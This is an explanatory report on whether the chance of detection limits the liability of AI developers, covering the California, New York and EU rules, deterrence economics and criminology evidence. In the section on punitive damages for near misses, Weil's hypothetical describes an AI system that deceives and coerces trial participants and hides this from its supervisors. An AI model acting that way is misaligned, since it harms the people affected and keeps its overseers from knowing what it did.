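# Detection Probability as the Binding Constraint on AI Developer Liability

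## What rules apply to AI training, and why might detection limit them?

AI developer liability covers the fines a company that builds AI models may owe a government for breaking rules and the money it may owe people its models harm. Most of the rules aimed at the largest developers date from 2024 or later. They require companies to publish safety plans, test models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents, while older copyright and privacy laws restrict the material a company may use. Such rules change a company's conduct only if it expects trouble for ignoring them, which depends on how likely punishment is (certainty) and how heavy it would be (severity).

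Much of the conduct these rules cover happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see it. Some legal scholars therefore suspect that enforcement is limited mainly by the detection probability, the chance that someone able to act on a given violation learns of it. The main rival explanation is that some violations are visible but go unpunished because the maximum fine is small or the responsible authority does nothing.

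### What training involves, and what shows from outside

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer collects and filters an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and computer code. A program then compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. After trillions of words, the developer moves to a smaller, chosen set of material, such as example answers written by people and problems with checkable solutions. Along the way, staff test the model for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They also add safeguards and decide whether to release the model.

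Some of these ingredients are much easier for outsiders to observe than others. Anyone can question a released model, and researchers can study its weights if the developer publishes them, but the weights contain no list of the texts used in training. Computing power is easier to detect. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that the most advanced models need thousands of specialised chips in power-hungry data centres, some of them visible in satellite images. Those images do not show which programs the chips are running. Procedures and tests are the hardest to observe. If staff skipped a test, or ran it after managers had settled on a launch date, the evidence is in the company's own files and its employees' memories. Outsiders cannot even question a model that the company keeps for internal use.

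### Four kinds of rule

A data rule limits the material a company may train on. Copyright law does this when it bars copying without permission. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act does it less directly, by requiring consent before a company collects scans of a person's face. Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook to build a facial recognition service. People sued under the Illinois act and other states' privacy laws, and Curl and Rozenshtein put the resulting settlement at $50 million. Few of the people who sued could have done so before January 2020, when Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* described what the then-obscure company was doing.

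A scale rule applies when a training run uses more than a set amount of computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take almost four months to reach that threshold. The act's text, archived in AGORA's public collection of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Only the developer can easily add up that total. The legislature seems to have noticed this difficulty, since the act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and, in doing so, to consider whether parties other than the developer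 could verify who falls under them.

A procedure rule governs how a company carries out training, testing or safeguarding. An unusual one, in California's SB 53, requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models and has, with its affiliates, annual revenue above $500 million. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The company therefore drafts the rule that binds it, and a vaguely worded framework is hard to violate. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), a survey of the state's laws posted on the forum LessWrong, Felix Moses observes that none of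 them sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

That may change. In November 2026, California published recommendations for state baseline standards and for independent testing at every stage, including training (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not enacted them.

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish information or report it to an authority. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). California allows 15 days. Both states also require a public transparency report by the day a new frontier model becomes available. A missing transparency report is easy to catch because anyone can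 look for it online. It is harder for outsiders to tell when a report leaves out a bad test result, and an incident that a company never reports may stay unknown to everyone else. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if they keep the full version for five years.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this design in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to devise their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and has public bodies check their claims. How well the scheme works therefore depends heavily on those checks.

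### Who can enforce what, and for how much

The American state laws are new and still changing. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) reproduces the current penalty section of SB 53, which has the same cap the legislature passed in 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference in fines is that New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. The Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* adds that New York can fine large developers up to $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of ownership and contact details with the Department of Financial Services.

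Illinois followed in 2026 with the same fines as New York. It is the only one of these states to require a yearly audit by an outside party with access to non-public information. The requirement takes effect in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), refusing a request for information is itself an offence.

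| Regime | Main duty | Who can enforce it | Most a developer can owe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish transparency reports; report critical incidents; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | State Attorney General only | $1 million per violation | AGORA; Counsel Stack |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents | State Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for ownership filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for filing failures | New York State Senate; Future of Privacy Forum |
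| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of training content; for the riskiest models, also evaluate, mitigate and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Act, Articles 53, 55 and 101; Stan |
| US copyright law | Do not copy protected works without permission, unless an exception such as fair use applies | The copyright owner, in court | The owner's losses plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement | Copyright Act, section 504 |
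| US negligence law | Take reasonable care to avoid harming people or property | Anyone the carelessness injured, in court | The harm done, up to what the company can pay | van der Merwe and colleagues |

The maximum penalty varies widely between these regimes. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe $600 million under the EU's percentage rule, while California's cap is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. California's penalty section also covers only large frontier developers. A start-up that crosses the computing threshold with $400 million in revenue must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but that section sets no fine if it fails to do so.

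### Penalties and damages

SB 53, RAISE and the AI Act impose regulatory penalties, which go to the state and require the authority to prove only that the company broke the rule, even if nobody was harmed. Damages go to a victim, who normally has to prove an injury and connect it to the company's conduct. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a developer whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during testing, and whose sloppy containment lets the worm escape onto millions of machines. The owners of those machines could sue without any AI statute, because ordinary negligence law already imposes a duty of care toward everyone the company foreseeably puts at risk.

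Damages depend on the size of the harm, so they can be much larger than a statutory fine. Clearview's settlement was fifty times California's maximum for one violation. Copyright falls between fines and damages, since the money goes to the owner but statutory damages require no proof of loss. Wilfully copying a thousand novels could cost a developer $150 million if their owners had registered them in time. Liability that large makes a small cap on fines a poor explanation for any developer's willingness to take the risk.

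However, a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to guard against a catastrophe that would cost more than the whole firm is worth. The victim must also know whom to sue. In their example, a criminal uses an AI system to help steal a person's bank login, and the person may never learn that AI was involved.

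Courts also often treat a company's breach of a statute as strong evidence of negligence when the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. A violation that carries a $1 million fine could therefore help a victim win a much larger judgment, but only after the harm has happened and the violation has been discovered.

### The claim about detection

A binding constraint is the factor that currently limits an outcome, so easing any other factor changes little. If a bakery has three bakers and one oven, and dough is already waiting for the oven, hiring a fourth baker adds almost no bread. The oven is the binding constraint, but once the owner buys a second one, the shortage may be of bakers. Parking enforcement works the same way. Doubling the fine barely changes where people park on a street that no warden ever visits. If there is already a warden at every corner but the fine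 is ten cents, hiring another warden would be a waste of money.

Curl and Rozenshtein apply this kind of reasoning to AI, writing that investment in "monitoring and detection infrastructure may be more valuable than increasing statutory penalties". They cite a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which found that the certainty of being caught and punished deters crime far more than the harshness of the punishment. They extend this finding to AI in one sentence, hedged with "may", and do not test it. Their paper is a primer for lawmakers and excludes the use of copyrighted material in training. Their claim could fail if, for example, a finding about individual offenders does not carry over to companies with legal departments.

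The passage before that sentence also leaves room for other explanations. Curl and Rozenshtein tell policymakers to ask whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are large enough to deter violations. They accept that a company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. They say it is easy to verify that a company submitted a model for review before release, but harder to verify that its internal practices match its public promises. In the harder cases, they say, enforcement relies on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which are more expensive and catch fewer violations.

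A violation leads to a sanction only if several steps all succeed. Somebody has to notice the violation, and word of it has to reach someone with the power to act. They then have to gather enough evidence to prove what happened, decide to bring a case, win it and collect the penalty. The sanction probability is the product of the chances that a violation is detected, proved and punished. If each of those three stages succeeds half the time, one violation in eight ends in a sanction. Multiplying the sanction probability by the size of the penalty gives the expected penalty, which economists assume a calculating company weighs against the gain from breaking the rule.

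The weakest step in enforcement can differ from rule to rule. If a developer launches a model without its transparency report, detection is close to certain, and any later failure of enforcement comes from the Attorney General's choices or the $1 million cap. But if a developer quietly skips a safety test it promised in its framework, no fine can be imposed, whatever its size, until an employee speaks up or an outsider gets access to the records.

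## How does the chance of being caught change what a penalty can do?

A developer that skips a safety test saves money, and perhaps weeks of delay, but risks a penalty later. Economists analyse such choices by comparing the gain and the risk in money terms. Jeremy Bentham did so in the eighteenth century, and Gary Becker revived the approach in the 1960s. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources in another way. He meant "crime" to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and the same reasoning applies to a company that breaks a regulation.

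### When breaking a rule pays

Let G be what the company gains by breaking the rule. The gain can be money it never spends. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a firm that does not buy pollution control equipment. Let F be the penalty and p the sanction probability. The threat deters when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

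pF ≥ G

Dividing both sides by F gives p*, the lowest sanction probability that will deter:

p* = G/F

If skipping a test saves a company €1 million and the fine is €10 million, the fine can deter the company only if the chance of paying it is at least one in ten. At one in twenty, the fine costs €500,000 on average, so the company can expect to gain by skipping the test.

This condition assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that a 10% chance of losing €10 million deters it as much as a certain loss of €1 million. Trout (2025) considers this typical of firms in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of whether insurers could make AI companies more careful. A smaller threat would deter a risk-averse company. Deterrence also depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught, as Craswell (1999) points out in *Deterrence and Damages*, so a regulator that gets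 better at catching violations deters no more until companies find out. F must include everything the company would lose, such as customers and blocked sales. If the authority also takes back the gain, the threshold drops to G/(F + G).

### Trading probability for penalty

Because only the expected penalty pF matters, a heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, take an act that does $1,000 of harm. If the authority catches one offender in four, a fine of $4,000 makes offenders pay $1,000 on average. If it instead caught one in ten and charged $10,000, offenders would pay the same average amount and the public would pay for fewer inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that, if offenders are risk-neutral, the authority should set the fine as high as it can and spend relatively little on detection.

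These fines follow the multiplier principle, under which the ideal penalty is the harm multiplied by 1/p. Its purpose is to make offenders bear the cost of the harm they do, so a company whose gain exceeds the harm will still go ahead. A legislature that wants every developer to carry out a particular test only needs to make skipping it unprofitable. Polinsky and Shavell describe a precaution that costs $700 and would prevent $1,000 of harm. With a 25% chance of punishment, any fine above $2,800 persuades a company to take it, although the multiplier principle gives a fine of $4,000.

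Doubling the fine and doubling the probability of a sanction have the same effect in this model, so the model alone provides no reason to think that detection matters more than severity. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed probability mattered more, and he noted that none of the prominent theories explained why. Detection can become the binding constraint for a purely calculating company only if something stops the fine from rising to compensate for a low probability of a sanction.

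### What a cap on fines does

Legal caps often keep penalties too low to deter. Suppose a large developer would save $20 million by skipping a safety step. Under California's $1 million cap, p*, the chance of being caught needed to deter the developer, would be 2,000%, which is impossible. Even if the Attorney General caught and fined every such developer, each would come out $19 million ahead. The cap is the binding constraint here, so better detection would not deter these developers.

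By contrast, under the EU's cap of 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million. A sanction probability of about 2% is then enough to deter it from breaking the rule to save €20 million. If breaking the rule brings in €200 million, perhaps because the company can launch a model earlier, the threshold is about 22%. The table gives the lowest sanction probability that deters a violation under each cap, treating a dollar and a euro as equal.

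| Gain from breaking the rule | Cap of 1 million (California) | Cap of 3 million (New York, repeat violation) | Cap of 900 million (EU, turnover of 30 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 50% | 17% | 0.06% |
| 20 million | No probability is enough | No probability is enough | 2.2% |
| 200 million | No probability is enough | No probability is enough | 22% |
| 1 billion | No probability is enough | No probability is enough | No probability is enough |

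These percentages are the combined chance of detection, proof and punishment, so the chance of detection alone has to be higher. Suppose the European Commission can prove half the violations it learns of, and fines the company in half the cases it proves. It would then have to learn of about 9% of violations to deter one that saves €20 million, and about 89% to deter one that saves €200 million. The percentages also assume the maximum fine. A company that expects to pay a tenth of the maximum, €90 million, needs to face a 22% chance of punishment before it gives up the smaller saving, and even certain punishment would not make it give up the larger one.

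The result for California assumes that the company's only cost is one $1 million fine. The cap applies to each violation, so if a court counted one skipped programme of tests as twenty violations, the fines could total $20 million, which would match the company's saving only if punishment were certain. Detection could also cost the company customers through bad publicity, even without a verdict or fine. If exposure would cost the company $200 million in lost business, a 10% chance of exposure would be enough to deter it even if the Attorney General never brought a case.

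Detection becomes the binding constraint when p is so small that no realistic fine can make up for it. If one skipped test in a thousand ends in a fine, deterring a developer from skipping a test to save €20 million takes a fine of €20 billion, two-thirds of a year's turnover for the company in the example. Few legislatures would allow a fine that large for a skipped test, and a smaller developer could not pay it.

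A low cap on penalties also weakens marginal deterrence, the incentive for someone who is going to break the law anyway to choose the less harmful offence. If a modest lapse already brings the maximum penalty, a developer faces no larger penalty for a reckless one.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company's wealth also limits the penalty it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied parties that cannot pay the full amount they are found liable for, and noted that these can be firms as well as individuals. Take a start-up worth $5 billion whose model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a $200 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society. But the start-up can lose only the $5 billion it has, so its expected loss is $50 million and the precaution is a bad investment for its owners.

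In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the "judgment proof" defendant, who can't pay the full award, from the "disappearing" one, who isn't caught. Earlier writers used the two terms interchangeably. A larger award can make up for a low chance of being caught, but it has no effect on a company that already stands to lose everything it owns.

Trout credits the economist T. Randolph Beard with identifying a complication. When a company expects an accident to bankrupt it, the money it spends on precautions comes partly from its victims, who would otherwise receive that money after the accident. This lowers the company's own cost of precautions and could even lead it to take too many. The effect shrinks as the accident becomes less likely, so it offers little protection against rare catastrophes.

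The law can get around a firm's limited wealth by punishing the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. If the law punishes only actual spills, the firm must be able to pay $10 million. If it punishes the use of the tank, an expected fine of $1 million gives the same incentive. The start-up in the earlier example could never pay for a $100 billion disaster, but it could pay a $2 billion fine for skipping the $200 million precaution. That fine would be enough if one in ten such lapses were punished.

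Procedure rules for AI punish the skipped precaution itself, so the difficulty moves from the company's wealth to the chance of being caught. A skipped precaution is easier to hide than a $100 billion disaster. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about roads, where a driver who speeds may be harder to catch than one who causes an accident. Procedure rules therefore avoid the problem of bankruptcy only if someone detects the violation.

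Trout examined which AI developers could go bankrupt from a $20 billion liability, roughly the most insurance any single company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could absorb the loss, but many start-ups probably could not. Those estimates date from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have become much richer since, so the warning now applies more to smaller developers. Trout had previously treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that other pressures mattered more, including the race for market share and the temptation to leave safety research to competitors.

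Legislators could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that either requirement can improve decisions about risk, though both may shut out some parties with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile. Insurance replaces a bill the company could never pay with a premium it must pay every year. The premium rewards care only if the insurer can observe it, and Shavell finds that compulsory cover weakens the incentive to be careful when insurers cannot. An insurer checking whether a developer ran its tests faces much the same problem as a regulator, although it can refuse to cover a company that won't open its files. Trout adds that ordinary policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves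 most of the economy uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

### When better behaviour changes the odds

The multiplier principle has critics even where companies can pay. Craswell calls it "almost never necessary" to achieve the right amount of deterrence. The usual argument for it assumes that the chance of punishment stays the same however a company behaves. In practice, he says, authorities may be less likely to prosecute a company that makes an honest effort, and such a company may be more likely to convince a court.

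His example is a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. By changing its operations, the firm could limit the damage to $5 million. The change reduces the average harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so it is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. If the firm has a 25% chance of having to pay for a leak, with or without the change, the change reduces its average liability by only $2,500. This incentive is too weak, but multiplying damages by four restores it to $10,000.

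Suppose the chance of liability is 25% for a careless firm and 10% for a careful one. With no multiplier, average liability is $15,000 for the careless firm and $5,000 for the careful one, and the $10,000 difference is exactly the right incentive to take care. Multiplying both firms' damages by four would raise that incentive to $40,000 and make firms spend far too much on precautions. Craswell shows that a separate multiplier for each defendant would also work, but with the strange result that after a leak the careful firm would pay $50 million and the careless one $24 million.

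A firm's incentive to behave better depends on how much doing so lowers its expected penalty. Even large fines give developers no reason to improve if the regulator cannot tell diligent developers from negligent ones. Modest fines may deter well when the regulator can make that distinction and the cost of good behaviour is also modest.

In private lawsuits, the size of the penalty also affects the chance of having to pay it, because larger awards lead more victims to sue. In a working paper, *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, Hylton and Miceli (2002) give an example in which only one injured person in ten sues. If courts multiply damages by ten to make up for the missing suits, and this persuades all ten people to sue, the defendant pays ten times the harm. Using data on American lawsuits, they roughly estimate that a multiplier of two would give the right deterrence for the tort system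 as a whole. Higher damages may also raise the prices customers pay. In simulations from Craswell's *Damage Multipliers in Market Relationships* (1996), this effect reduced the best multiplier by 4% to 40% when the victims were customers who disliked risk.

These objections weaken the case for the multiplier more than the case for the simple threshold p*. Craswell accepts that if a company can avoid all liability by meeting a clear standard, the penalty only has to be large enough, and making it larger does no harm. A rule that requires a developer to run a specified test is close to that case, as long as the authority never punishes a developer that ran it.

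### Punishing the innocent

No authority is that accurate. Let q be the chance that it punishes a company that obeyed the rule. An obedient company then pays qF on average. A company that breaks the rule pays pF on average and gains G, so breaking the rule pays only if G is larger than the difference between those two amounts. The condition for deterrence becomes

(p − q)F ≥ G

Polinsky and Shavell show that letting guilty parties off and punishing innocent ones both weaken deterrence. Punishing the innocent does so because a company that may be fined anyway has less to lose by breaking the rule.

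With a fine of €900 million and a gain of €20 million, the chance of fining a violator (p) must exceed the chance of fining an innocent company (q) by at least 2.2 percentage points to deter the violation. Suppose an overeager regulator fines 6% of violators and 5% of innocent companies. Breaking the rule then adds only €9 million to a company's expected fine, so it still pays. A more careful regulator that fines 4% of violators and 1% of innocent companies catches fewer offenders but deters the violation, because breaking the rule adds €27 million to the expected fine. It also treats law-abiding companies more fairly, since their average fine falls from €45 million to €9 million.

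The same arithmetic applies to any technical test for violations. If a regulator punished companies based on a test alone, deterrence would depend on the gap between the test's true and false positive rates. A test that flags 60% of violators and 55% of innocent companies would deter no better than one that flags 5% of violators and no innocent ones.

Mistaken punishment can also drive companies away from useful work or lead them to spend too much on precautions that protect them only from the regulator. If companies dislike risk, it is another reason to keep fines lower, because law-abiding companies often far outnumber violators and all of them face the risk of a wrongful fine. An authority can demand stronger proof, but it will then probably let more guilty companies go. Whether deterrence improves depends on whether the chance of punishment falls further for innocent companies or for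 guilty ones.

### Damages for near misses

Some harms are too large for any court to deal with. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, and even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair or socially undesirable.

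Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, argues that courts should charge developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens, using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, say that courts should ordinarily award them only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. An uninsurable catastrophe is an extreme case, since the developer would avoid paying most of the damages even if everyone knew it was responsible. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore proposes punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more.

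His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it has trouble recruiting volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the court awards each participant an extra $20 million.

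Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, $2 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause, so CP/CT is $100,000 divided by $10 million, or 1%. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of the same measure over all the compensable harms. The last term directs more money to injuries closely linked to the catastrophic risk, so that a company cannot avoid the penalty just by preventing accidents that had little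 to do with that risk.

The formula makes a developer pay for the full risk on average only if CT is the harm it could have expected before deployment. If the clinical trial had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, expected compensable harm was $1 million, and the formula gives total punitive damages of $20 billion. Weil suggests that a court could instead estimate the harm the system actually did, which brings the total back to $2 billion. The developer would then pay $2 billion one time in ten, or $200 million on average, for a risk worth $2 billion. The $20 billion figure corrects the average but could bankrupt many developers, which the proposal is meant to avoid.

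Existing law would not allow most of this. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and due process concerns have made them reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that there is no precedent for basing the award on harm that never happened, and concludes that legislation is a likelier route than the courts. Weil also wants strict liability for some AI harms, under which the developer pays even if it took reasonable care. That would raise the sanction probability, because victims would no longer have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

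Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that harms reliably linked to uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that courts would estimate the link inconsistently and with incomplete information. Trout adds that the resulting signal to developers would be so indirect that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. Weil's answer to the estimation problem is that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. This is a fair reply to people who favour regulation, but a regulator doesn't have to put a dollar figure on the risk in each case and defend it on appeal.

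Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee for each training run above a computing threshold, based on a regular survey of experts about the risk. The survey would pay respondents whose answers are more common than other respondents predicted, a method designed to reward honesty. Developers would owe the fee before any harm occurred, and it would not depend on a victim finding a lawyer. But it would depend on developers' knowledge of their own systems, and Trout acknowledges that they would have a reason to understate the risks. The proposed remedies are to pay much more for honest answers or to ignore a developer's answer when setting its own fee.

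Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a system based on American nuclear law, in which developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for the worst accidents, but only up to a cap that insurers could cover. Trout notes that a company's solvency usually limits its liability anyway, so a cap may encourage less carelessness than it appears to. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI, so developers should keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

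The most serious weakness of Weil's plan, which he concedes, is that it works only if developers expect small accidents to come before large ones. A company that thinks small accidents are unlikely has little reason to fear the damages. In a discussion of the proposal, Weil also agreed that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the underlying danger, which is why he puts so much weight on the link between the two. Concealment is a similar risk, because with $2 billion at stake the developer would have a strong reason to keep the trial's participants from learning that an AI system deceived them.

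## Does certainty of punishment matter more than severity, and is that true of companies?

In Becker's model, doubling a fine deters a calculating offender as much as doubling the chance of paying it. Researchers have tested that prediction on real offenders since the 1960s, and most reviewers of the results think the chance of being caught matters a good deal more than the severity of the punishment. Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University, whose 2013 review Curl and Rozenshtein cite, returned to the evidence in a 2017 book chapter, *Deterrence*. It traces the idea to the Enlightenment philosopher Cesare Beccaria, who held that a moderate punishment makes a stronger impression than a cruel one if people feel sure it will come.

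Nagin narrows the claim to apprehension, concluding that its certainty deters more than the severity of the legal consequences that follow. A prison sentence requires an arrest, a prosecution, a conviction and a judge's decision to impose it, each with its own probability, and he says nearly all the convincing evidence concerns the arrest. For a company, the nearest equivalent of apprehension is detection, whereas Becker's probability covers every step from detection to payment.

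### Longer sentences

The earliest studies compared American states and found less crime where a larger share of criminals went to prison, but no reliable connection between crime and sentence length. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) explains that these comparisons prove little because crime and punishment affect each other. A crime wave that overwhelms the courts can make prison less likely, so low certainty can be a result of crime rather than its cause.

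Incomplete crime records can also make certain punishment appear to deter crime when it has no effect. Suppose a state has 10,000 burglaries a year and sends 500 burglars to prison, a rate of 5%. If its police record only half the burglaries, its recorded burglary rate halves and its apparent imprisonment rate doubles to 10%. Comparing it with an identical state that has complete records would then seem to show that certainty deters burglary.

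Nagin relies instead on five later studies that separate cause from effect more convincingly. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay, which the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Jail was very likely for anyone who kept refusing, which fits Beccaria's view. But Nagin points out that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. A certain consequence need not be harsh, but it deters people only if they dislike it enough.

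The other four studies looked at heavier sentences. California's "three strikes" law threatens people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies ("strikes") with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two strikes to people with one strike who had been tried for a second but convicted of an offense that didn't count as one. The two groups were alike in age, race and time spent in prison, but arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing a third strike. So severity did deter crime, but it took an enormous increase in the threatened sentence. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes were worth.

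Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, sent gun cases against people with felony records to the federal courts, where sentences were much longer than under state law. Raphael and Ludwig compared homicide arrests of adults, who faced the threat of longer sentences, with those of juveniles, and gun homicides in Richmond with those in cities where homicide had previously followed a similar trend. They found no sign that the longer sentences deterred anyone.

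Punishment gets abruptly tougher when a young person legally becomes an adult, and two studies tested whether this reduces offending. Lee and McCrary followed individual criminal histories in Florida and found only a tiny drop in offending at 18, which could easily have been chance. Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young Americans and found that young men noticed the change. On average, they put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached adulthood. But their own reports gave no convincing evidence that they offended less.

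Nagin combines these results in a graph of crime against sentence length. The line falls steeply at first, because a short sentence deters far better than none, and then flattens out, because adding years to an already long sentence changes little. The people in the fine-payment trial were on the steep part, and those in Richmond were on the flat part.

Some evidence favours severity more strongly. When Italy released prisoners early under a mass pardon, each faced serving the rest of their sentence if they reoffended. Drago and colleagues found that a 10% longer threatened sentence was associated with 7.4% fewer new convictions. A review by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving questions whether this is deterrence, because prisoners with less time left to serve had also spent longer in Italy's overcrowded prisons, which may have made them more likely to reoffend.

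### More police

The evidence for certainty comes mainly from changes in policing that were not caused by changes in crime. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud rose less. Klick and Tabarrok studied four terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003, which put perhaps 50% more police on the streets around the National Mall. Crime there fell during the alerts. Shi found that crime rose substantially in Cincinnati when officers cut back on arrests after a police shooting, riots and a federal investigation.

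Where officers patrol also matters. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd picked some of these hot spots at random and roughly doubled patrols there, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Braga reviewed nine hot-spot evaluations. Seven found significant reductions, and crime did not simply move to nearby areas.

Patrols seem to work mostly by discouraging people before they act. Nagin calls this the police's role as sentinels and thinks it is the main way they deter. He finds much less evidence that catching more offenders afterwards deters others. Faster responses to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call long after the offender has left, and better detective work probably does not raise the risk of arrest much either. This makes the research hard to apply to hidden violations.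 An AI developer that skips a safety test does it in private, so a visible officer outside would make little difference, as with fraud in wartime Denmark. The closest thing to a patrol would be a routine inspection that the company knows is coming.

Economists read the evidence much as Nagin does. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), Chalfin and McCrary reviewed about twenty years of research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. They described the overall evidence for deterrence as mixed. The US Justice Department's popular summary of Nagin's work, the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), makes a much bolder claim, that the chance of being caught is "a vastly more effective deterrent than even ...". Nagin himself is more cautious. He and Durlauf call their conclusions tentative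 in their 2009 review, and in his later chapter he says that research on policing does not address whether making prison more likely after an arrest deters people. That leaves open whether a higher chance of prosecution would.

### Why being caught might hurt by itself

One explanation for why certainty deters more than severity is that an arrest is already a punishment. Family and friends may disapprove and an employer may fire the person before a trial, whatever the eventual sentence. Criminologists call this fear of arrest, and Nagin notes that these informal penalties may far exceed the formal ones.

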